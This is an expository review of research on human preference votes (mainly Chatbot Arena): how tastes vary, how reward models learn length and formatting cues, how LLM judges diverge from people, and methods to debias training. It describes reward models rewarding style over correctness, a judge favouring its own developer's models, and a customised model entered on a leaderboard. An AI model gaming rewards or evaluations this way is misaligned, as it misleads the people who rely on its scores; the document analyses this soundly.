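Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They asked GPT-4o to explain each of 18,319 votes from an early Arena release. It produced 4,469 different preferences, which the researchers grouped into broader categories. 21 of these categories covered more than 89% of the preferences. The most common were clarity (48% of votes), thoroughness (39%), accuracy (29%) and concision (15%).

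The researchers also asked 50 people to choose from a list of reasons why earlier voters had preferred the winning answers. They chose "other reason(s)" only 8% of the time, so the list seems to cover most of the explanations people find plausible. But neither these people nor GPT-4o had cast the original votes, so their explanations may not be the voters' actual reasons.

The list shows which qualities people care about, but not whether they want the same amount of each. Thoroughness and concision are both on it, and a voter who wants one will often reject an answer with the other. Two people can judge answers by the same 21 qualities and still prefer different models. For example, GPT-4 ranked first overall, but on the votes that GPT-4o attributed to concision, GPT-3.5 ranked first and GPT-4 third.

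The reasons voters give also depend on the subject. In computer science, the main reasons are accuracy, clarity, thoroughness and concision, while humour and engagement rarely appear. In the arts and humanities, engagement, originality and humour appear more often, and the four main computer science reasons appear less often than average. A difference between two voters may therefore disappear when they make the same request.

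### Where groups of raters conflict

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, compared seven datasets without deciding in advance which features to look for. They first removed prompts with objectively correct answers, for the same reasons as Wedgwood and colleagues. Their method has four steps:

1. Turn each answer into an embedding and subtract one answer's embedding from the other's. The result represents how the two answers differ.
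2. Train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes each difference using only a few features from a limited list. Here the list had 32 features, and about four applied to each pair.
3. Show a language model five pairs in which a feature is strong, and ask it to describe the feature in words. A second model then checks the description on other pairs.
4. Use logistic regression to estimate how each feature affects the vote when the answers are equally long.

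These features captured about two thirds of what a reward model could predict about the votes. In every dataset, people preferred direct, relevant answers, and they preferred structured formatting to plain paragraphs.

Other preferences conflicted between datasets. Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to win on Arena and Reddit but less likely to win in HH-RLHF, a dataset of judgments that Anthropic collected from hired raters. Arena's voters liked an informal tone, but participants in PRISM, a study that encouraged people to discuss contentious subjects, disliked it more than any other feature in the comparison.

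Refusals had the largest effect on Arena, lowering an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points. In many of these cases, one model had correctly refused a harmful request and the other had complied. In HH-RLHF, complying with violent or illegal requests lowered the win rate by 14 points. To measure the effect on Arena's ranking, Movva and colleagues reversed votes in which people had preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 rating points, and 16 of the 30 models moved by at least 50.

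These conflicts don't prove that the groups' lasting tastes differed, because the datasets also differ in their prompts, answers and instructions. The same person might upvote a joke on Reddit and dislike it in a conversation about abortion.

The Community Alignment dataset records which rater made each judgment and includes many judgments from some raters. Movva and colleagues used it to estimate how each feature of a response affected each rater's preferences. Raters differed most in whether they preferred paragraphs or bulleted lists. Lists were much more popular overall, but an estimated 18% of raters preferred paragraphs. Because this estimate uses the same raters' judgments across conversations, it is stronger evidence of lasting taste than disagreement over a single pair of responses.

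Knowing how much a rater liked paragraphs helped only a little in predicting their votes. After the model learned this taste from 16 of a rater's conversations, its accuracy score on the rater's other conversations rose by about 1%. Learning several tastes at once might help more.

### Personal rankings from a few dozen votes

If tastes differ enough, each person should have their own ranking of models. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, calculated such rankings for the 115 users in an early Arena release who had voted at least 25 times. The average correlation between a user's ranking and the overall ranking was 0.04 using the Bradley–Terry model and 0.43 using Elo ratings calculated from the same votes.

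The researchers suggest that the Bradley–Terry model is more sensitive to individual preferences. A simpler explanation is that these users cast too few votes. They sent 59 different prompts on average, and there were 20 models, so each model appeared in only about six of a typical user's battles. If a model wins all of its battles, its best-fitting Bradley–Terry score is infinite. Elo starts every model at the same score and moves it by at most 32 points per battle, which limits how far a few lucky wins can raise it.

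The higher Elo correlation is also evidence of shared preferences. The Elo ratings use only the user's own votes, so those votes must partly agree with the crowd's, even if the Bradley–Terry fit doesn't capture that agreement.

By a rough calculation, chance alone would make personal rankings differ even if all users had identical tastes. With six battles per model, each score has a standard error of at least 140 rating points. If the models' true scores had a standard deviation of 100 points, the correlation between personal rankings and the true ranking would be no more than about 0.6. The observed 0.43 is therefore consistent with real differences in taste, but much smaller ones than a reader would infer from 0.04.

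Gârbacea and colleagues also tried to predict each user's scores from the topics and writing style of their prompts. Compared with giving everyone the average ranking, this reduced the error by 35% for Elo and 12% for Bradley–Terry. The true gains are probably smaller, because they tested the predictions on only 18 users and used the same 18 to choose the design of the prediction model. Any real gain could also come from differences in users' tasks rather than their tastes. Someone who mostly asks about history may favour different models from someone who mostly asks about science, even if they would agree on any given answer.

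### Estimating tastes from single votes

Fradkin and colleagues also used their choice model, which estimates the value of accuracy, to estimate how widely tastes vary. They assumed that each user's coefficient for a feature is drawn from a bell curve, and estimated the average and spread of each feature's curve.

Researchers can measure this spread without following individual users, because varied tastes change the vote totals. Suppose answer A has an advantage of 1 in log-odds over answer B because it is more accurate, and B contains a table. If nobody cares about tables, A wins 73% of the votes. If half the voters like tables enough to add 2 to B's value and half dislike them equally, A wins 27% of the votes in the first group and 95% in the second, or 61% overall. If greater accuracy affects the vote less when only one answer has a table, that is evidence that people disagree about tables.

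The table shows the results for four features. The figure for bold text comes from the published averages and spreads.

| Difference between the answers | Win rate with average tastes | Users with the opposite taste |
|---|---|---|
| Includes emoji | 52% | 46% |
| Includes a table | 54% | 42% |
| One standard deviation more bold text | 51% | About 41% |
| One standard deviation longer | 60% | 9% |

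Some people like emoji and others dislike them, and these preferences nearly cancel out, so emoji seem almost irrelevant on average. Most people like longer answers and differ mainly in how much they like them.

Users also differ in how much they care about accuracy. An estimated 16% give it no weight, while a user at the 75th percentile gives it 1.6 times the average weight. The 16% estimate depends on the assumption that nobody prefers inaccurate answers. Without that assumption, a model in which 10% of users mildly prefer inaccurate answers fits the votes equally well. Some of these apparent tastes may come from mistakes by the language model that scored accuracy.

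Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found that Arena votes between closely related models are more one-sided than the models' Bradley–Terry scores predict. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of votes with a winner, but their results against other models implied 60.3%. Varied tastes could explain the gap. Related models tend to write alike, so voters' tastes in style affect the vote less and the difference in quality shows more clearly. However, similar answers may also be easier for any one voter to compare, and Bakshi and colleagues note that Arena's data can't separate the two explanations.

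### What knowing the user could be worth

To see how much these tastes matter, Fradkin and colleagues simulated 1,000 users and a system that chooses among answers from ten models. They compared this system with always using Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model for average tastes.

| What the system knows | How it chooses | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Best of ten answers | 54% |
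| The user's tastes | One model for all the user's prompts | 55% |
| The prompt and the user's tastes | Best of ten answers | 65% |
| The prompt and 40 of the user's past choices | Best of ten answers | 60% |

When the system picked one model for each user, it chose a model other than Gemini for 53% of users. Basing the choice on the user's tastes as well as the prompt raised the win rate from 54% to 65%, which suggests that differences between people matter more than differences between prompts.

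Part of the 65% win rate comes from having ten answers to choose from. When all ten came from Gemini, a system given the user's tastes still won 61% of the time. When the system had to choose a model before seeing any answers, using the prompt and 40 past choices, it won only 54% of the time.

These are predictions from the choice model, not votes by real people, and they assume that each person's tastes stay the same over time. Arena links only some votes to the same user, mostly within one sitting, and Fradkin and colleagues didn't use those links. As they acknowledge, they can't tell whether two people have different tastes or one person wants different things at different times.

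Differences between prompts could also be mistaken for differences between people. Almost anyone might want a table in a comparison of two phones but not in a love letter. The choice model describes each prompt with only three scores. If those scores miss this distinction, the model's estimates will show some users liking tables and others disliking them, and will overstate how much knowing the user helps predict choices. Following the same people across both kinds of prompt would show how much of the estimated variation is lasting taste.

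### Rising standards

People's standards can also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1,260,967 Arena votes comparing models that stayed fixed from May 2023 to August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In the 14 pairs with enough votes in both years, that share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

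The share rose partly because individual voters became harsher. Among voters seen over at least a month, it rose by 1.90 points a month for the same voter. People who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote. Arena identifies voters by network address, so one "voter" may be several people, but this alone wouldn't produce a steady rise.

Harder prompts explain little of the change. The rise was 1.57 points a month after controlling for the language, difficulty and other recorded features of the prompts, and 1.30 points a month on easy English prompts. Voters may have come to expect more or learned to notice more flaws, but their votes don't show which.

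The order of the models was much more stable. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend, even as voters rejected both answers more often. That share fell during 2023, but there were far fewer votes that year. Rankings based only on which answer won should be less affected by rising standards than studies that also use "both are bad" votes. Fradkin and colleagues use these votes to help estimate the spread of tastes, and they combine data from 2024 and 2025. If standards kept rising, some of that change could appear in their results as a difference between people.

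## What reward models learn from the two kinds of prompt

Developers who train on votes usually first train a reward model to predict which answer people will choose, then train the language model to write answers that score well. If the reward model scores answers higher for length or bold text, the language model will write longer answers and use more bold text, including on prompts where few people want either.

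### The Bradley–Terry loss

A reward model is usually a language model whose last layer outputs one number instead of text. It reads a prompt *x* and an answer and gives the answer a score *r*. For each vote, training adjusts the reward model to reduce

loss = −ln σ(*r*(*x*, chosen answer) − *r*(*x*, rejected answer))

where σ is the logistic function. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a score for each answer instead of a strength for each model. If the chosen answer scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the predicted chance of the actual result is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are the other way round, the loss is 1.31.

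Because it reads the text, the reward model can also score answers that nobody has voted on. The language model writes new answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the ideal result of this process:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(*r*/β)

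A larger β means a stronger penalty for change.

This step can make a model almost always write what only a modest majority prefers. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a long list of party ideas and 40% prefer a short one. The reward model's loss is lowest when it scores the long list ln(60/40), or about 0.41, higher than the short one. If the original model wrote each kind half the time and β is 0.1, the trained model will write the long list about 98% of the time.

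### Why length is learned along with correctness

A reward model can't look up whether an answer is correct, so it has to score the answer from its text. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs in which the model can't distinguish the correct answer from the incorrect one. Voters chose the correct answer every time, and it was the longer one in 600 of the pairs. The loss is lowest when the model scores the longer answer 0.41 higher, even though voters didn't choose answers for their length. A million pairs with the same proportions would give the same result.

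*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a reward model can learn to rely on a cue such as length. The cue may differ on average between chosen and rejected answers, or it may be correlated with the qualities that voters want. Collecting more votes from the same source does not fix either problem.

Their analysis assumes that voters don't care about the cue itself. Many Arena voters probably do like longer answers, up to a point, but the training loss is the same whether they wanted length or something that came with it. The reward model also takes the prompt as input, so it could learn that length helps an itinerary and spoils a haiku, but only if it has enough votes on both.

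*One Bias After Another* (2026) found length biases in every reward model it tested, but in different directions. An older model did no better than chance at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, but usually picked the correct answer when that answer was made wordier. Several newer models penalised wordiness. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) identifies paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text as other cues that can affect scores.

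### Accuracy on correctness tests and subjective votes

Jia and colleagues tested seven reward models on RewardBench 2, which mostly measures whether a model can recognise correct answers, and on their subjective Arena votes.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Subjective votes |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 84.1% | 68.7% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 78.4% | 66.9% |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.2 3B | 74.7% | 66.9% |
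| Skywork v0.2, Llama 3.1 8B | 71.8% | 62.1% |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, RB2 version | 68.2% | 60.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Base, RB2 version | 64.9% | 61.0% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 59.0% | 62.3% |

The columns have different baselines. Guessing scores about 25% on RewardBench 2, where most questions have one good answer among four, and 50% on subjective votes. The best model is therefore about 59 points above chance on RewardBench 2 and 19 points above it on the votes.

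Models that did better on one test tended to do better on the other, but the gains were much smaller on subjective votes. The last model in the table scored 12.8 points below the older Skywork model on RewardBench 2 but matched it on the subjective votes.

### Creative writing with the errors removed

Some subjective votes still depend on mistakes. Ying, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, tried to remove these cases from WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of creative texts. They built it in four steps:

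1. Two writing instructors drafted tasks in 51 categories, from poems to marketing emails, and Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded the drafts into full prompts.
2. Twenty language models each wrote five answers to every prompt.
3. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the answers for serious grammar mistakes, factual inconsistencies or failure to follow the prompt.
4. Trained raters scored the remaining answers from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A pair was kept only if at least two of three raters favoured the same answer, the scores differed by at least one point, and there was no large difference in length or similar confounder.

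The last check doesn't seem to have worked for length. The preferred English texts average 1,450 words, compared with 840 for the rejected ones. The medians are closer, at 962 and 792, so a minority of very long texts accounts for much of the gap. Some objective differences may remain too, because the scoring guide gives a 1 to texts with flaws such as being in the wrong language.

The seven reward models averaged 58.2%, and 14 LLM judges averaged 53.9%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

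Four of the reward models output only a score, and they averaged 52.7%. The other three write out their reasoning before choosing, and they averaged about 65% across both languages. Ying and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps, and their abstract gives 81.8% for this design, but that is the English score of one model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B. The other two reasoning models scored between 50% and 63%, and one score-only model reached 62.6% in English, so the design's advantage comes largely from RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B. Reasoning didn't consistently help the LLM judges either. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1% in English, while Doubao 1.5 Pro, which doesn't reason at length, scored 68.7%.

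The published results also probably contain a copying error, because two unrelated score-only models have identical English results in seven of eight genres. Leaving out either model's row raises the average for score-only models to only about 53.5%. Ying and colleagues also emphasise large differences between genres, such as one model's 18.2% on Chinese poetry, but judging by the percentages, that score is probably two correct out of only 11 pairs.

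### Weak models or a low ceiling

A reward model without information about who is voting can't predict every vote when people disagree. It predicts the most votes correctly by always choosing the answer that most people prefer.

No model passed 70% on the subjective votes, which Jia and colleagues attribute to human raters agreeing with each other only 70% to 80% of the time. But that agreement rate doesn't determine the highest accuracy a model could reach. Suppose two randomly chosen people agree on 70% of response pairs. If opinion splits 82 to 18 on every pair, a model that always predicts the majority choice is right 82% of the time. If everyone agrees on 40% of pairs and opinion splits evenly on the rest, the same model is right only 70% of the time. The highest possible accuracy on the Arena votes could therefore be just above the best model's 68.7% or well above it. The agreement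 rates also come from other datasets, so the true range is uncertain.

The older reward models were below the ceiling, since newer ones beat them by about five points. Jia and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on their subjective votes, without giving it any information about what the voters wanted. Its average accuracy rose only from 62% to 63%. The Skywork V2 models learned patterns that this training missed, perhaps because it used fewer than 10,000 votes.

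A low ceiling on accuracy is a less convincing explanation for reward model scores near 50% on WritingPreferenceBench. Requiring two of three raters to agree is a weak filter, since two will always agree if nobody calls a tie. But the preferred English texts averaged 2.9 out of 3, well above the 1.6 for the rejected ones. One reward model also matched the raters on 82% of the English pairs, so the low scores mostly reflect weak models.

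### How LLM judges differ from people

Wedgwood and colleagues had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash judge their 27,734 subjective pairs. Each model agreed with the human choice about 70% of the time and with the other two about 82% of the time.

The judges could agree at these rates even if they had no preferences of their own. Suppose each person votes with the majority on 75% of pairs, each judge does so on 90%, and their errors are independent. A judge would then agree with a person on 70% of pairs and with another judge on 82%, which is exactly the observed pattern.

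The stronger evidence is the difference between the features that the judges and people favour. All three judges tended to prefer answers about concrete structures and measurable processes, while people preferred answers that allowed for flexibility and uncertainty. People were also more favourable towards answers about personal growth and resilience, relative to answers about emotions and empathy. When one answer complied with a harmful or inappropriate request and the other refused, GPT-5.1 and Claude favoured the compliant answer about six percentage points less than people did.

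Some differences are unrelated to the answers' content. Claude picked the second answer 61% of the time, although the order was random. GPT-5.1 chose answers from OpenAI models 12 percentage points more often than people did, partly because it cited safety problems in them less often.

The gap was much larger on Reddit questions about law and academic life, where GPT-5.1 agreed with users only about 30% of the time, well below chance. On academic questions, users preferred short, informal replies, while GPT-5.1 preferred long, formal ones. On legal questions, users liked suggestions of lawsuits, surveillance equipment and calling the police more than GPT-5.1 did.

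*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) found that LLM judges put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety, and that the judges' preferences didn't correlate with separate measures of safety, knowledge and instruction-following.

### Telling a judge to put correctness first

One simple response is to tell the judge that accuracy matters most. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) tested this on 500 coding and mathematics prompts from Arena-Hard, a benchmark built from difficult Arena prompts. GPT-4.1 compared the same answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini twice, first with the usual instructions and then with instructions to rate a correct answer above a more helpful but less correct one.

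GPT-4.1 mini's overall score fell by 0.49 points on a scale of 0 to 100, with an interval from −1.90 to +0.95. The result changed on 26.9% of individual prompts, but about 20% changed even when Yorke repeated the same instructions, so most of the changes came from instability in the judge. The new instructions added about 6.7 percentage points.

The experiment compared only two models, so it can't show how a full ranking would change. Even without new instructions, ranks varied between runs, with GPT-4.1 mini placing 11th, 7th and 11th among 28 models in three runs. The experiment also doesn't show that the new verdicts were better, because few of the prompts had answers that Yorke could check. On one prompt with a checkable answer, the usual instructions produced a decisive win for a program that failed all three supplied tests, while the accuracy-first instructions favoured the one that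 passed. But a later run with the usual instructions also favoured the program that passed.

The unstable verdicts matter more for training than for ranking, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in an overall score, but each one changes a label that a reward model learns from. The experiment had no subjective prompts, where an instruction to favour correctness would often give the judge little basis for choosing between responses.

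### Taking length out of the reward

The most direct remedy for length bias is to subtract points for each token. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with the best reward model from Jia and colleagues' comparison, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens.

| Measure | No penalty | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Correct answers on TriviaQA (open factual questions) | 56% | 41% |
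| Average stated confidence | 80% | 84% |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |

Answers became 17% shorter, but the model also became less accurate and more confident. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, so testing on MMLU alone wouldn't have revealed the problem. Training without the penalty didn't change accuracy or confidence.

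Lamparth and colleagues argue that removing one cue shifts optimization pressure to others. A length penalty, for example, discourages expressions of doubt because they add words, and reward models already tend to favour confident answers. Shorter answers may also leave out reasoning that would have helped the model get the facts right.

Another approach corrects a trained reward model's scores by estimating how reward rises with length and subtracting that trend. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published version of this correction on five reward models. Across all answers to AlpacaEval's general instructions, the average size of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037.

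However, the corrected scores still depended on length in comparisons between answers to the same prompt, which are the comparisons that matter in training. On AlpacaEval, the four strongest reward models now scored shorter answers higher. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all five scored longer answers higher, and the four strongest did so more than before the correction. A correction that seems to work on average can therefore leave opposite length biases on different kinds of prompt. When the reward models picked the best of several answers, results on AlpacaEval improved in two cases and worsened in two, and accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3.6 points in one.

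Developers can also separate length from quality while training the reward model, for example by giving it a separate output for each and then using only the quality score. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing biases in preference-based training. None gave enough information to show that its method had removed a bias without creating another, and in five of them answer quality fell in at least one test.

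### Training on pairs matched for style

Developers can also add pairs that differ only in style and label each answer the winner half the time, instead of changing the score. Moya and colleagues call these pairs ties and used them with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on votes without a separate reward model. DPO uses the same loss, but an answer's score is β times the logarithm of the factor by which the answer's probability has changed since training began.

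If the two answers in a tie differ in score by *m*, the average loss over the two possible labels is

−½ [ln σ(*m*) + ln σ(−*m*)]

The loss on a tied pair is lowest when *m*, the difference between the two scores, is zero, so training pushes the scores together. The slope of the loss, ½ tanh(*m*/2), is also zero there, so a tie that the model already scores equally provides no training signal. Moya and colleagues select the ties with the largest score differences.

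They tested this on a Llama model with a billion parameters. In one task, the safer of two answers was always the correct choice. It usually contained more emoji than the other answer in the training data, but fewer in the test data. With 500 selected ties, the model chose correctly 68.4% of the time, compared with 59.3% for 500 random ties. In a hotel recommendation task, the figures were 92.1% and 74.6%. Selection also reduced the number of ties needed, since 300 selected ties beat 750 random ones on hotels.

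These tasks were easy to control because deleting emoji doesn't change the rest of the answer. Creating ties for length or tone is harder, since rewriting an answer often changes its content. The tie label may also be wrong, because some formatting helps readers and tastes differ.

*Patterning in Practice* (2026) estimates how much each existing pair contributes to a reward model's reliance on surface cues, reweights the pairs, and retrains the model. This doesn't require writing new pairs.

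### Style-debiased DPO

*Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) describes a method for teaching a model facts. Each training pair has a reference answer, labelled as chosen, and the model's own answer, labelled as rejected. But the model's answer is often correct too and differs only in wording or length. In those cases, ordinary DPO makes a correct answer less likely because of its style.

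Their method has three steps:

1. An LLM judge scores how well the model's answer agrees with the facts.
2. If the answer is wrong, training favours the reference answer as usual. If it is right, training reverses the labels and favours the model's own answer.
3. The reversed pairs receive a weight of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of pairs in which the model's answer is wrong.

With 300 pairs and *p* equal to one third, 100 pairs push towards the reference style with a weight of 1 and 200 push away from it with a weight of one half. The two pushes cancel, leaving the difference in facts. They cancel exactly only at the start of training, and only if the style difference is the same in every pair.

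| Test | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | Style-debiased DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 56.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| AToKE (facts that change over time) | 88.5% | 73.8% | 98.2% |

The QuALITY figures are the best results during training. Ordinary DPO reached 56.5% with other settings, which was still close to the starting point. A method that corrected only for length reached 57.3%, so length was only part of the problem.

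The method requires a judge's verdict on every pair and a reference answer for every question. It also lowered performance on general tests by about one percentage point. Training for too long made some answers repeat themselves until they hit the length limit, with 2.8% of answers affected at the best point on QuALITY and 14% by the end.

Neither test used human votes. The method is also hard to apply to subjective prompts, because two good poems, for example, have no factual difference for the judge to find. If every pair differed only in style, *p* would be zero, the reversed pairs would have no weight, and the model would learn nothing.

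### Stating what the reader wants

A reward model could also be given a criterion for comparing answers. Jia and colleagues trained one on the criteria that GPT-4o had suggested for their subjective votes. Each vote gave two training examples with the same answers but opposite criteria and opposite labels. Their model takes the prompt, the criterion and both answers together and predicts which answer fits the criterion better.

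The 4-billion-parameter model averaged about 95% on the test sets, compared with about 84% for GPT-4.1. The 95% isn't comparable with the 68.7% for predicting votes, because GPT-4o wrote each criterion after seeing both answers, so the criterion largely reveals the label. The result shows that a small model can apply a stated preference, but doesn't show whether it can work out what a voter wants.

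Part of the gain comes from evaluating the two answers together. A version trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, which scores each answer separately, averaged only 71%. The more accurate design therefore does not produce the single score per answer that most training methods use. It also requires someone to state a criterion, and users may not know what they want before they see the answers.

When they do know, the language model that suits them can depend on the criterion. Of 12 models, DeepSeek-R1 ranked first for in-depth analysis and last for concise answers, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rankings were the reverse.

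### Meta's two versions of Llama 4

In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick on Arena that differed from its public release. The experimental version ranked second. After users raised questions, Arena added the public version, which ranked 32nd, according to news reports.

In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference." Arena added that Meta's reading of the rules did not match what Arena expected. Arena changed its policies to prevent similar confusion.

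The statement doesn't explain how Meta customised the model, so the case isn't direct evidence about reward models. Presentation seems to have been part of the experimental version's advantage, since it fell in Arena's ranking when Chen and colleagues controlled for tone and emoji as well as length and formatting. Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles. Sorting them by type of prompt would show whether voters favoured the model mainly on open-ended requests or also on questions with a checkable answer.
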